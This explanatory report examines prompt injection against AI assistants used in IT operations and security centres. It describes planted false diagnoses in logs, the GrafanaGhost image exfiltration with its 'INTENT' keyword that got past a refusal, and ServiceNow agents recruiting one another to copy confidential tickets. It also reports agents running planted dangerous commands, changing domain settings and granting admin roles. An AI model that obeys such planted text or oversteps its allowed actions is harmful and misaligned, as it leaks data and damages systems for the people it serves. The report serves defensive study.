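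Attackers now have little success with blunt orders. Pasquini and colleagues tried ten common ones, three times each, on an agent running GPT-4o, in the setup they had found easiest to attack, and none succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in 54% of the runs, and in 43% it ignored the text and diagnosed something else. But false explanations delivered in the same way to the same application succeeded in 97% of runs, averaged over two models and two agents.

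The researchers call this technique adversarial reward-hacking. Reward hacking is when an AI system meets its stated goal through a shortcut that its designers did not intend. Here the attacker provides the shortcut by planting text that contains both a cause and a fix, which the agent has been asked to find.

A model can't simply learn to ignore advice in logs, because many legitimate programs print error messages that recommend a command. The model sees only the recommendation, so it has little evidence of whether the program or an attacker wrote it. In *LogJack* (Shah, 2026), GPT-4o refused an obvious planted order in all five trials, but in five out of five trials it carried out another order that cited an invented operating procedure. Mistral's Devstral 2 ran a planted command that widened an account's permissions, explaining that the logs documented the resolution.

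### Tests on agents that diagnose faults

Pasquini and colleagues assume an attacker who can use the target's public website but has no account on its internal systems. The attacker does not know which model or agent the target runs, or whether a person approves the agent's repairs. The attacker tries to make the agent choose a repair that weakens the target. The researchers tried three kinds: installing software from a source the attacker controls, downgrading a program to a version with a known flaw, and loosening a security setting.

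A tool built to automate the attack explores the target's public site and sends faulty requests that carry the planted text, with no information about which ones the target will record. In a run against a social network application, 120 requests left 29 tainted records. A burst of failed requests can also set off the alert that starts the agent, so the attacker can choose when the investigation happens.

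The main experiment tested two diagnosis agents from AIOpsLab on three applications, using two models, GPT-4o (August 2024 version) and GPT-4.1 (April 2025). With three kinds of harmful repair and five runs of each combination, there were 180 trials. The agents recommended the attacker's repair in 90% of them, with a rate of 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1. In a smaller test with GPT-4.1, the agent ran on a schedule instead of responding to an alert, and the attack still succeeded in 11 of 15 runs.

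The attack's success rate also depended on each application's telemetry. It was lowest of the three, at 82% of runs, on a hotel booking application that recorded only the web addresses of requests, where URL encoding garbled the planted text. It was 92% on an online shop, which produced a lot of other telemetry, so the agent was less likely to come across a tainted record.

An attack counted as successful if the agent's final recommendation matched the attacker's, as judged by another model, o4-mini. The researchers checked 20 of these verdicts by hand and found no errors. Whether harm follows depends on who or what applies the recommendation. The test applications were healthy apart from the errors the attack caused, so the agent had no genuine fault to find instead of the planted one. During a real outage it would have one, and the attack could succeed less often.

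Agents often added true details to the false diagnosis. In one run, the planted text blamed the web server in general terms, and the agent looked up the exact version installed, which the attacker had not supplied, and included it in its explanation. An engineer who checked the version would find it correct and might then trust the rest of the answer more (see *Whether human review catches the errors*).

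Shah, an independent researcher, tested more and newer models on 9 and 10 April 2026. The models acted as assistants for debugging cloud services, with tools to read logs and run commands. The test software intercepted every command before it could take effect. Shah wrote 32 planted texts and ran each five times, giving 160 trials per model for each wording of the assistant's instructions. Shah also ran ten harmless logs five times each to see what the models did without an attacker.

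| Model | Ran the planted command | Ran it when told not to execute fixes | Ran any dangerous command | Ran a dangerous command on harmless logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 99.4% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 42.5% | 0% |
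| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 19.4% | 0% |

The first column of figures counts only cases in which the model's first dangerous command exactly copied the planted one. The third counts any dangerous command, so it has to be compared with the last column, which shows the model's behavior on harmless logs. Claude Opus 4.6 ran dangerous commands about as often on harmless logs as on logs with planted commands, so the attack may not have caused most of its 15.6%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran no dangerous commands on harmless logs but ran them in 19.4% of cases with planted commands. It never copied the attacker's command, but the planted text still seems to have led it to make changes it would not otherwise have made.

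Llama 3.3 ran a dangerous command in response to 44% of the harmless logs. Some of those logs listed the steps staff had already taken to resolve past incidents. If an assistant repeats an old repair because a log mentions it, the assistant can cause an outage with no attacker involved.

Telling the assistant to report its findings and not execute any fixes cut the rate to 2% or less for every model except Llama. This instruction is easy to add, but the assistant can still use its tools, so the protection depends on the model obeying it over the attacker's instruction. The test also counted commands and did not grade reports, so a model that ran nothing may still have recommended the attacker's fix to the engineer.

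Models that noticed an attack didn't always resist it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged the planted text in 115 of 160 trials but ran a dangerous command in 31. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one planted text as suspicious and removed the web address that would have sent data to the attacker, but it ran the rest of the command, which altered a production setting. So a warning in the assistant's answer doesn't guarantee that its actions were safe.

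Shah's results have limits. One person wrote all the planted texts, the study used simple pattern matching to classify commands as dangerous, and the assistant could run almost anything. An attacker could do less with a commercial product that had a short list of approved functions.

### Hiding an attack from the security team

Attackers whose targets have a security operations center (SOC) usually want the assistant to overlook something. One web request can carry both an attack on a database and text that gives an innocent explanation for it. Even an assistant with no tools can do damage if that text causes it to mark the attack harmless.

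In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested this in May 2026 on one small OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini. They generated 200 log entries for each condition, 120 of them recording attacks, and planted text in the attack entries. The model had to label each event, summarise it or recommend a response. The planted text came in four styles: a direct order to disregard instructions, a false claim to come from the security team, an imitation of the product's own output, and text made to look encoded.

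Direct orders never got an attack labelled harmless, but false claims of authority did in 68% of cases when no defence was in place. Summaries were the most vulnerable, with forged output succeeding against 96% of them. Very few of the summaries that were successfully attacked contained the word "benign". They left the attack out, softened it or concluded that nobody needed to act. A product that only checks its assistant's output for wrong labels would therefore miss nearly all of these errors.

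*Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) describes a similar study. It used three language models already in production use and 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. Without defences, the attacks succeeded 83.4% of the time on average and 88.2% at most. The attackers' aims included hiding activity, extracting information, taking over the assistant's output, and creating false alarms, which can hide a real attack by distracting analysts.

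These results also make the accuracy figures that vendors quote less reliable, because those figures usually come from past alerts, and the attackers behind them didn't know a language model would read them. The hypothetical SOC in the previous section receives 20 real attacks a day, and its assistant catches 19. Suppose every attacker starts adding a note that works a third of the time, which is roughly how often false claims of authority succeeded against one of Pandey and Bhujang's defended setups. The assistant would then catch about 13 attacks a day, but its score on last year's alerts would be the same.

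### Attacks on products in use

The clearest case in a shipped product is Gemini Cloud Assist, the assistant in Google's cloud platform. The security company Tenable found that the assistant read raw log entries and could follow instructions inside them. In the demonstration described in Tenable's *The Trifecta*, researchers sent a web request to their own test service with text planted in the browser identifier. When they asked the assistant to explain the resulting log entry, its summary included a phishing link, which leads to a fake page that steals passwords.

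The user would have had little chance of noticing the planted text, because the dashboard showed it only to someone who expanded the details of the prompt. An ordinary question about why an application was failing for some people could make the assistant fetch the tainted entry, even if the user had not selected it. The assistant could also query the customer's inventory of cloud resources. Tenable argued that an attacker should be able to make it put the results into a link, but demonstrated only the phishing.

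Tenable reported the flaw on 19 December 2024, and Google confirmed a fix on 5 March 2025, according to Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability*. Tenable rated the risk as medium and did not name the version of Gemini involved. Google's fix stopped log summaries from turning text into clickable links, which blocks one way of stealing passwords or data (see *What the assistant can reach and how data can leak*). Tenable mentions no change to how the assistant reads logs, and an attacker does not need a link to make the assistant give a false explanation of an outage.

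More recent cases involve general-purpose agents that customers connect to their monitoring and security products. In June 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* reported on tests by Tenet, a startup that sells protection for AI agents. Tenet sent fake error reports containing commands to Sentry, a product that collects software errors, using a key that websites publish by design. Agents that customers had asked to fix their errors ran the commands 85% of the time. The tests covered Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and the agents ran the commands even when instructed to ignore untrusted data.

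In August 2026, Tenet presented attacks through Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry at the DEF CON security conference. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* describes a demonstration in which an agent read a blocked request in Cloudflare's records and changed the company's domain settings to resolve a supposed finding. The change would have sent web and email traffic to the attacker. The attack worked nine times out of ten on Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6.

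The same model never ran a planted command in Shah's 160 trials four months earlier. The software around the model was different, though, and a researcher preparing a demonstration can keep rewording the text until it works. Tenet also ran a lab test in which one AI session wrote attacks for another, and each refusal revealed wording that the target would accept. Shah's 32 texts were fixed in advance, so the zero result is reassuring about those texts but much less so about an attacker who can try again. Tenet has a product to sell, and its figures also need independent replication.

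In Tenet's attack on Sentry, the product's built-in assistant, Seer, read a planted error report and included the attacker's fix in its own analysis. A coding agent then received that analysis, treated it as Sentry's finding and ran the attacker's code. Once an assistant has restated planted text in its own words, the next person or agent to read it can no longer see that it came from outside.

Some agents catch planted text. Eye Security found that OpenClaw, an agent that can read its own logs to troubleshoot itself, stored text from outsiders word for word in those logs. In Eye Security's controlled test, OpenClaw detected the planted text and raised an alert. OpenClaw's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

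### Filtering and sanitising the input

Filters that look for prompt injection perform poorly on logs. Shah tested several of them on every planted text. Microsoft's Prompt Shield caught 1 of 32, Google's Model Armor caught none, and an open-source detector from ProtectAI caught 1 and wrongly flagged a harmless log. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results of tool calls. The filters caught the same texts when Shah removed the log formatting around them. Timestamps, service names and error codes apparently make a planted instruction look like routine operational data.

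False explanations are even harder to filter, because they may contain no instruction to detect. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, false explanations got past Microsoft's filter and Meta's Prompt Guard 2 every time. The best of the three detectors, DataSentinel, caught 15%. When Shah reported the failure of Model Armor, Google replied that such bypasses fall outside its reward programme, however serious they are. Customers can't assume that a vendor will treat a gap in a filter as a flaw it must fix.

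Another approach is to label log fields as untrusted in the instructions to the model. Pandey and Bhujang tested the label alone, the label with a filter that removes suspicious phrases, and the label with answers restricted to a fixed form. The last combination, which they call their strongest defence, reduced the average attack success rate from 26.6% to 11.8%. But that average covers four styles of attack, one of which never worked. An attacker would use whichever style works best, so the table gives the success rate of the most effective style for each task.

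| Task | No defence | Fields labelled untrusted | Labelled and filtered | Labelled, fixed-form answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label the event | 68% | 17% | 22% | 33% |
| Summarise the event | 96% | 75% | 35% | 38% |
| Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
| Average of all styles and tasks | 26.6% | 17.3% | 13.2% | 11.8% |

Measured this way, restricting the answer's form had no clear advantage over filtering, and for labelling events it did worse than only marking untrusted fields. A fixed form stops the model from writing something misleading, but it doesn't stop planted text from affecting which answer the model chooses. Differences smaller than 7 to 9 percentage points could be due to chance, and the results come from one small model tested on artificial logs.

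Pasquini and colleagues propose a defence, AIOpsShield, that removes outsiders' text altogether. Before the agent goes into service, a tool sends a unique marker through every public entry point it can find, then searches the telemetry for it. An outsider can write anywhere the marker appears. A language model drafts a template for each kind of record that contains such a place, and the researchers advise staff to check the templates by hand.

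Once the agent is running, AIOpsShield replaces values supplied by outsiders with neutral labels before the agent reads the telemetry. A user name might become "User#12", and the same name always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one user caused forty errors. Staff can still read the original log.

When the researchers repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. The shield reduced the agent's accuracy only slightly. On 12 diagnosis and repair tasks, each run three times with GPT-4.1, the agent succeeded in 18 of 36 runs without the shield and 17 with it.

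The protection depends on the setup phase finding every entry point. Templates can also fail on records with no regular structure, and a software update that changes the log format would presumably require new templates. An attacker who can tamper with the agent's tools or another source it reads bypasses the shield completely.

A more basic problem in security work is that AIOpsShield relies on outsiders' text being of little use for the task. That is reasonable when a service has failed because of a wrong port number, but in a SOC that text is often the evidence. The web address that the shield would hide may contain the signs of an attack on a database, and a phishing triage agent can't judge an email it can't read. Pasquini and colleagues expect their attacks to carry over to SOC assistants, but they tested the defence only on fault diagnosis.

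Customers can use the same marker idea for a harmless check. An employee enters a made-up word as a user name on a company login page, waits for the failed login to reach the logs, and asks the assistant about recent failures. If the answer includes the word, text from outsiders reaches the model unaltered. If it doesn't, the vendor may be removing the word, or the assistant may not have retrieved that record.

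Several partial defences together do better than one. Karanjai and colleagues combined input filtering, stricter instructions and checks on the output, and cut successful attacks by 90.4%, with 8.4% still getting through. They also found a way around filters that examine one entry at a time: splitting the planted text across several log entries, for the model to piece together, succeeded 76.4% of the time. And attackers can repeat themselves. If each attempt had an independent 8.4% chance, the chance of at least one success in ten would be

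$$1 - (1 - 0.084)^{10} \approx 58\%$$

Attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, because a text that fails once may well fail again, but an attacker can vary the wording.

Shah therefore recommends limiting what the assistant can do, so that safety doesn't depend on spotting the planted text. An assistant with no tool for changing permissions can't change them, whatever the logs contain, and a person or a gate can stop other harmful changes (see *When the assistant changes a live network or security control*). Those limits help less with triage. The model in Pandey and Bhujang's tests had no tools, and its summaries still left out the attacks.

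## What the assistant can reach and how data can leak

Limiting an assistant's access also protects data, because the assistant cannot reveal records it cannot read. How much it can leak depends on what it can access and on the ways its output can leave the company.

### Whose permissions the assistant uses

Suppose a junior analyst at the company with the Leeds office asks, "Has anything unusual happened on the finance director's laptop this week?" The laptop has two malware alerts, which every analyst is allowed to read. The company is also investigating the director for copying files, and only three people are allowed to see that case.

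If the assistant works under the analyst's own permissions, it finds the two alerts and nothing else. Engineers call this delegated or on-behalf-of access. With a shared service account, one software account fetches the data for everybody, so it needs enough access for the most senior person who uses the assistant. The junior analyst's question could then bring back the investigation, unless the product adds its own filter.

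The assistant can also have its own identity, with permissions that an administrator chooses for its job. An agent that triages malware alerts doesn't need access to insider-risk investigations, and without that access it can't reveal them. If an agent triages insider-risk alerts, it has to read those investigations, so the customer must control who sees its output.

Delegated access is a good defence against curious colleagues, but staff often have more access than they use. An analyst may have kept permissions from a project that ended two years ago and never opened the files, but an assistant can search them in seconds. Office assistants that follow the user's permissions, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, share this problem.

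Delegated access also does little against an attacker who plants an instruction in text and waits for someone with the right permissions to ask the assistant about it. If the head of security asks for a summary of a ticket that contains a planted instruction, the assistant can follow that instruction with the head of security's permissions. The assistant is then a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

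| Identity | What the junior analyst learns | What planted text can reach |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own permissions | The two malware alerts | Everything the person asking can reach, so most when an administrator asks |
| A shared service account | The alerts and possibly the investigation | Everything the account can reach, whoever asks |
| Its own identity, limited to malware alerts | The two malware alerts | Malware alerts |

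A product can combine two of these checks. If $U$ is the set of things the person asking may do and $A$ is the set the assistant may do, the assistant's scope for that question is

$$S = U \cap A$$

This expression does not include the attacker's own permissions, which is why a confused deputy is useful to an attacker. The customer's only option is to make $U$ or $A$ smaller. ServiceNow's *Permissions-based access control* describes a feature that does this, called role masking. Administrators list the roles that an agent may inherit from the person who starts it, so an agent started by an administrator need not have all of the administrator's powers.

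### What Microsoft and Grafana allow by default

Security Copilot normally uses delegated access. Microsoft says that the product's two roles, owner and contributor, let people use the assistant but don't give them access to security data. An analyst who wants to ask about incidents in Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM, also needs a Sentinel role.

Session sharing weakens this protection. When someone shares a session, Security Copilot doesn't check whether the recipient is allowed to see the underlying data, and the session includes every prompt and answer. If a senior analyst asks about the finance director, receives details of the investigation, and later shares the session to show a junior colleague one malware alert, the colleague can read those details too. Only people the creator chose to share the session with can open it, even if one of them forwards the link.

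Since 5 January 2026, Microsoft has switched on Security Copilot automatically for eligible customers on its E5 plan. By default, the assistant can query data from Microsoft 365 services, including Purview, which handles data-loss and insider-risk alerts. Several administrator roles also become Security Copilot owners automatically, including the role that manages staff laptops and phones. Owners can change whether Microsoft may review the customer's data, so a device administrator may have this control over security data without anyone having meant to grant it.

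Microsoft at first gave contributor access to everyone in a customer's organisation. Some customers still have this setting, so those who joined early should check it. This access does not expose any security data by itself, but it lets anyone in the organisation receive a shared session.

Grafana Labs makes Grafana, which displays metrics, logs and business data from many systems on shared dashboards. Its assistant is off until an administrator enables it for each installation, according to Grafana Labs' *Manage your data privacy and security*. The assistant follows the user's permissions. It keeps a searchable memory of the customer's dashboards and infrastructure. Grafana Labs' *Manage Assistant access with RBAC* states that the assistant filters results from this memory by what the user may see. If it can't verify a user's permissions to infrastructure data, it denies access.

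That protection is weaker in two cases. The filter for infrastructure data works on whole data sources, so if one source holds the logs of all thirty offices, anyone allowed to query it can presumably ask about all thirty. Also, some customers who run Grafana on their own servers have only the basic roles. Grafana Labs explains that with these roles the assistant can read for a Viewer and can also create, write and delete for an Editor. A company that made its engineers Editors so they could adjust dashboards has therefore also let the assistant create, write and delete on their behalf.

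### What connectors add

A connector lets an assistant read or change another system, such as a ticket queue, a code repository or a chat service. Many connectors now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic published in 2024. A program called an MCP server lists the functions the assistant can call and describes each one.

Connectors make assistants more useful because the cause of an outage is often in a different system from its symptoms. They can also change which identity the assistant uses. Security Copilot uses delegated access for Microsoft's own plugins, but Microsoft notes that a plugin with its own sign-in determines the authentication instead. If an administrator sets up such a plugin with one powerful account, a junior analyst may be able to query the connected system with that account's permissions, despite the rules that protect Microsoft's own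 data.

One person's decision to add a connector may apply to every user. In Grafana, adding an MCP server for the whole installation requires administrator-level permissions. Grafana Labs advises customers to review the security implications before connecting one, which is sensible but leaves the assessment to the customer.

The number of possible leaks grows faster than the number of connectors. If an assistant can both read from and write to $n$ systems, it can carry material from any one of them into any other, which gives

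$$n(n-1)$$

routes. Three systems give 6 routes, and ten give 90. Most will be harmless, but an administrator who approves the tenth connector on its own merits is also approving 18 new routes. A support queue that customers can write to and a wiki that only staff can read may each be safe until one assistant connects them.

### How data get out

Data leaks when it reaches a place the attacker can read. The simplest route is a link. The attacker plants text with instructions for the assistant to add a link to its answer, with confidential data at the end of the address. If the user clicks the link, the attacker's server receives the full address, including the data.

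An image can leak data without the user clicking anything. Many assistants write their answers in Markdown, a simple text format in which a short code makes the browser display a picture from a given address. The browser requests the picture as soon as the answer appears. That request can contain a list of the company's unpatched firewalls, and the picture may be only a single transparent dot.

Some assistants can also fetch web pages themselves, for example to look up a vulnerability. An attacker can then plant instructions that make the assistant request a web address with stolen data in it. The request usually comes from the vendor's servers, so controls on the customer's network may not detect it.

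Data can also leak without leaving the product. An assistant that can send email or update a ticket may put confidential material where an attacker with a low-level account can read it. An agent with harmless tools may also gain access to dangerous ones by handing a task to another agent.

### GrafanaGhost

In April 2026, Noma Security disclosed an attack on Grafana's AI features that it called GrafanaGhost. The attack used an image to carry data out. The attacker needed no account with the target company, according to CyberScoop's *‘GrafanaGhost’ bypasses Grafana’s AI defenses without leaving a trace*.

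The attacker first had to get text into the company's Grafana environment. Noma's researchers created a web address with extra parameters that Grafana would process as a log entry. According to SecurityWeek's *GrafanaGhost*, they said they could guess the form of such an address for any company using Grafana. The text contained an instruction for the assistant to display an image from a server the attacker controlled.

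The researchers faced two protections. The model initially recognised the instruction as an attack and refused, but they found that including the keyword "INTENT" made the model treat it as a legitimate request.

Grafana's software also checked image addresses to block images from other sites. The check treated any address starting with a slash as a file on the same site. But browsers read two slashes as the start of an address on another site, and SiliconANGLE (2026) explains that such an address passed the check. The browser then requested the image from the attacker's server and sent the company's data with the request.

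Grafana Labs patched the part of its software that displays images, but it disputes how serious the flaw was. Noma claimed that the theft happened in the background with "zero user interaction". Joe McManus, Grafana Labs' chief information security officer, replied that an attack would have needed "significant user interaction". In a statement in Hackread's *GrafanaGhost Vulnerability Allows Silent Data Theft via AI Injection*, he said that the user would have to tell the assistant repeatedly to follow the instructions in the logs, even after it warned that they were malicious.

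Noma rejected this. According to a daily.dev summary of an article in Dark Reading, a security news site, Noma replied that the attack took fewer than two steps and the user saw no warning.

The difference matters a great deal to customers. SecurityWeek describes the attack as starting when a user interacts with a log entry, which is hard to reconcile with "zero" interaction. But engineers open log entries all day, so requiring that step would protect almost nobody. Few engineers, however, would insist several times that an assistant obey text it had just called malicious. Both companies may be describing something they saw, because a model can warn about one wording and follow another. An independent tester would have to repeat the attack on the unpatched version to settle the question.

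McManus also said there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, and that no data had leaked from Grafana Cloud, the company's hosted service. The statement about leaked data does not cover customers who run Grafana on their own servers. Noma's Sasi Levi told CyberScoop that the outgoing request looks like normal AI behaviour, so these customers may find it hard to check for leaks themselves.

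Like Google's fix for Gemini Cloud Assist, the patch blocked one route for leaking data. Planted text may still be able to make the assistant leak data by another route, such as a connector that can send messages.

### ServiceNow Now Assist

IT departments use ServiceNow's platform to handle tickets, including reports of outages and security incidents. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed that someone with permission only to create tickets could use the platform's AI agents, called Now Assist, to read other people's tickets.

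In the test AppOmni describes, Costello gave an administrator access to two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents. One read tickets and categorized them, and the other could read, create and update records. Costello then signed in as a low-level user and created a ticket with instructions in its description for any agent that read it. The agent was to copy the text of another ticket, which this user was not allowed to open, into the new one. If it couldn't do this alone, it was to look for other agents that could.

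The administrator asked the first agent to categorise the new ticket. That agent had no tool for editing records, so the platform found the second agent, which read the confidential ticket and copied its text. The low-level user could then read the copied text in their own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

The agents acted as confused deputies. They ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the task, although the person who had written the instruction had almost none. In further tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to email data out of the system.

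The hand-off between agents changes the expression for access scope. If $A_1$ to $A_n$ are the powers of the $n$ agents that can call on one another, then planted text that reaches any of them can potentially use

$$S = U \cap (A_1 \cup A_2 \cup \dots \cup A_n)$$

The agent that sorts tickets can reach the tools of every agent it can recruit, so a review of only its own tools makes it look safer than it is. Adding a more powerful agent to the group widens the ticket agent's reach without any change to its settings.

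Three defaults made the recruitment possible. ServiceNow's standard models supported it, agents published to the same chat channel joined the same team, and publishing an agent made it discoverable to the others. AppOmni says administrators often don't realise their agents have been grouped.

ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the product was working as intended, and updated its documentation. Costello told The Hacker News (2025) that the discovery was alarming because it "isn't a bug in the AI" but expected behaviour under certain default settings. This is in one way worse for customers than a bug, because a vendor normally fixes a bug for everyone, whereas each customer has to find and change these settings itself.

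The attack worked only when the agents' tools ran without asking for approval. ServiceNow has a setting that forces all of an agent's tools to run this way, but it is off by default. AppOmni sells a product that monitors such agents, and Costello chose the agents for the test. The demonstration is still convincing proof that the attack is possible, but it doesn't show how many ServiceNow customers have a vulnerable combination.

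### What the vendor and model provider receive

Even without an attack, asking the assistant about the finance director's laptop sends data to the vendor and to any separate model provider. The table compares what Microsoft and Grafana Labs say about their own assistants.

| | Security Copilot | Grafana Assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Microsoft's Azure data centres | Anthropic, Google Vertex AI or Amazon Bedrock, among others |
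| What the vendor keeps | Prompts, retrieved data, answers and uploaded files | Conversation history |
| What an outside model provider keeps | Microsoft does not share the data with OpenAI | Nothing after producing the response |
| Use for training | Not for foundation models; for Microsoft's own security models if the customer agrees | None |

Microsoft normally stores Security Copilot data in the customer's home region, but it may process prompts elsewhere. If the data is stored in the EU, Microsoft processes prompts there too. For other customers, it can by default process them in the United States, the United Kingdom, the EU, or Australia and New Zealand, depending on capacity. The company with the Leeds office could therefore have its data stored in Britain and its questions processed in the United States.

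*Microsoft Security Copilot*, by the security consultancy Bridewell, quotes Microsoft as saying it won't list Security Copilot as part of its EU Data Boundary, the commitment to keep customers' data in Europe. EU customers therefore can't assume that the commitment covers the product, although their data does stay in the EU while stored if they haven't agreed to share it with Microsoft.

Security Copilot keeps sessions for as long as the customer subscribes. Microsoft deletes the data within 120 days of the customer closing the service, or within 30 days of a request. Anyone who reads a year of an analyst's questions can learn what the company was worried about and what it failed to find. Customers therefore have reason to delete old sessions before the subscription ends.

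Microsoft's documents give different defaults for human review of customer data. For E5 customers enrolled automatically, both options that let Microsoft staff review their data are off by default. An older document, from when the product was called Copilot for Security, says that data sharing is on by default. It also gives two periods for deleting shared data after a customer withdraws, 30 days in one place and up to 180 in another. Customers who adopted the product early should check the setting itself, and any customer that needs a firm deletion date should get it in the contract.

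Customers also depend on the vendor to keep their data separate from other customers' data. This separation can fail without any AI being involved. Grafana Labs has described a fault in its hosted metrics service, in which a change meant to improve error messages corrupted memory. Parts of one customer's metrics could then appear in another customer's error log. The fault affected a small group of customers. An assistant reading such a log would have no indication that the numbers belonged to a different company from the one asking.

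Model providers have their own retention rules, which may change when they release a new model. From June 2026, Anthropic required businesses using Claude Fable 5 to let it keep their conversations for 30 days, including some businesses whose contracts had promised no retention. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* reports that Anthropic could keep flagged content for up to two years. After many businesses declined to use the model, Anthropic announced a plan to store the 30 days of conversations on servers the customer chooses. It let eligible companies use the model with no retention until the new system was ready. OpenAI offers approved businesses its most capable models with no retention.

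Both companies want to look for misuse across many requests because some attacks can't be seen in any single one. This is reasonable, but security teams' ordinary questions contain malware, stolen passwords and attack commands, so their conversations may well be more likely to be flagged than other customers'. Customers should therefore ask a vendor which model the assistant uses and whether the vendor will tell them before switching to one with different retention rules.

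A breach in November 2026 showed that a contract may not describe what a supplier's systems do. Notion, which sells software for notes and documents, used a company called Fireworks AI to run some of its models and analyse how customers used its assistant. Attackers broke into Fireworks and took transcripts of conversations with the assistant. Notion's own systems were not breached, and the incident affected less than 1% of workspaces, according to UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to the Fireworks AI Hack* (2026).

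Fireworks had agreed not to keep this data, but HeadTopics' *Notion AIデータ漏洩で法人向けZDRプランでもリスク* (2026) reports that the service Notion was using did keep it. Customers on Notion's no-retention plan may also have been affected. Most of the records did not identify an account, but they included whatever users had typed. Notion told affected users to change any passwords or access keys they had pasted into a chat.

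Customers also learned of the theft late. Fireworks notified its partners on 2 November but at first believed that the attackers had reached only artificial test data. It confirmed the full list of stolen data on 8 November, and Notion began telling its customers the next day. Notion's product is not a network or security tool, but it has the same kind of supply chain. An engineer who pastes a switch configuration into an assistant may be sending the passwords in it to a company they have never heard of, and may not learn of a theft for a week.

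### Limits that help, and what they cost

Customers can restrict what the assistant reads, separate reading from writing, block outgoing requests or connect fewer systems. The table assesses each remedy against the two attacks, based on the published descriptions. Nobody has tested these assessments experimentally.

| Remedy | Effect on GrafanaGhost | Effect on the Now Assist attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
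| Least privilege | Less data to steal | Stops it if the agents can't read the confidential ticket | Incomplete answers |
| Separate identities for reading and writing | None | Stops the copying unless someone approves it | Delays |
| Blocked outgoing requests | Stops it, if the block covers the user's browser | None on the copied ticket | No outside images or web lookups |
| Fewer connectors, smaller teams of agents | Little | Stops it if the two agents can't call each other | More manual work |

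Least privilege means giving the assistant only the access its task requires. It is the most general remedy because it limits every kind of leak, but it can also make diagnoses worse. In the online-shop case described earlier, a model identified the wrong service as the cause until it could read one more set of logs. An assistant with too little access may give a confident wrong answer instead of no answer. A customer who limits access should choose a product that lists what it could not read, as Cisco's Reasoning mode does.

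A less burdensome remedy is to have the assistant investigate under an account that can't change anything, and to use a second account that makes changes only after approval. With this setup, the agents in the Now Assist attack could still have read the confidential ticket, but they could not have copied it without someone's approval. AppOmni similarly advises that any tool that edits records or sends email should wait for the user's approval. However, approval adds a step during an outage, and a tired administrator may approve the copying anyway (see *Whether human review catches the errors*). Separate accounts also don't prevent leaks through images, because an assistant that can only read can still put data in an image's address.

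Blocking outgoing requests deals with that gap. Bradley Smith of the security company BeyondTrust told SecurityWeek that the danger of GrafanaGhost depended partly on whether a customer had such controls. Allowing only a short list of sites works best, because an attacker can register a new address in minutes. The block also has to apply wherever the request starts. A filter on the office network won't protect an engineer working from home unless the laptop's traffic passes through it, and it won't stop the vendor's server from fetching a page. Data can still leak through a permitted site if the attacker can read something stored there.

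An assistant that answers questions about the customer's own network loses almost nothing without outside images. Security analysts would miss web lookups more, because they often need to check an unfamiliar address or a newly published vulnerability. A separate search tool with no access to the customer's telemetry would meet most of that need, though analysts would have to switch between two windows.

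Removing connectors reduces an assistant's main benefit, which is comparing several systems at once. Staff will then compare them by hand, and some will paste logs from one system into the assistant, where no permission check applies. Splitting agents into small teams, as AppOmni recommends, keeps more of the benefit. The agent that reads tickets from outsiders can be in one team and the agent that edits records in another, although a request that needs both will then take two steps.

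Customers can test the assistant's permissions before they give everyone access to it. An administrator signs in with a junior analyst's account, asks about a record that the account can't open, and repeats the question through each connector. If the record appears in an answer, that connector is probably using someone else's permissions. The test takes a few minutes and needs repeating whenever someone adds a connector or an agent, because either can expand what the existing ones can reach.

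## When the assistant changes a live network or security control

An assistant with permission to make changes can take an office offline without any attack or leak. The damage depends on what it changed, how soon somebody notices, and whether staff can still reach the system to reverse the change.

### What a wrong action costs

The table gives typical results for six actions. Any of them can be far worse on the wrong device.

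| Action | Harm if it is wrong | When the harm shows | Whether staff can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate a computer | One employee can't work, or a service stops if the computer is a server | Within minutes | Usually, within minutes |
| Disable an account | A person can't sign in, or automatic jobs fail | Minutes for a person, weeks for a monthly job | Yes, but staff must rerun missed jobs |
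| Edit a firewall rule | Too strict: work stops. Too loose: systems are exposed | Too strict: minutes. Too loose: perhaps only after a break-in | The rule, yes; a theft, no |
| Change routing | Traffic disappears, goes in circles or bypasses a firewall | Seconds for lost traffic, much longer for a bypass | Yes, if engineers can still reach the routers |
| Close an alert | An intruder carries on unobserved | Days or weeks | Staff can reopen the alert but not recover the time |
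| Roll back software | Old flaws return, or the old version can't read new data | Minutes for a crash, longer for damaged data | Often, unless data has changed |

When the assistant mistakenly blocks something, the error usually shows quickly because people complain, but a change that allows too much can go unnoticed for months. For example, if the assistant makes a firewall rule too loose, everything still works, and the first person to notice may be an intruder. A vendor that counted complaints after each change would record that rule as a success.

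Some blocking mistakes also take time to appear. For example, an assistant might disable an account because nobody has signed in with it for three weeks. If that account runs the monthly payroll, the payroll will fail on payday a week later, and few people will connect the failure with the disabled account.

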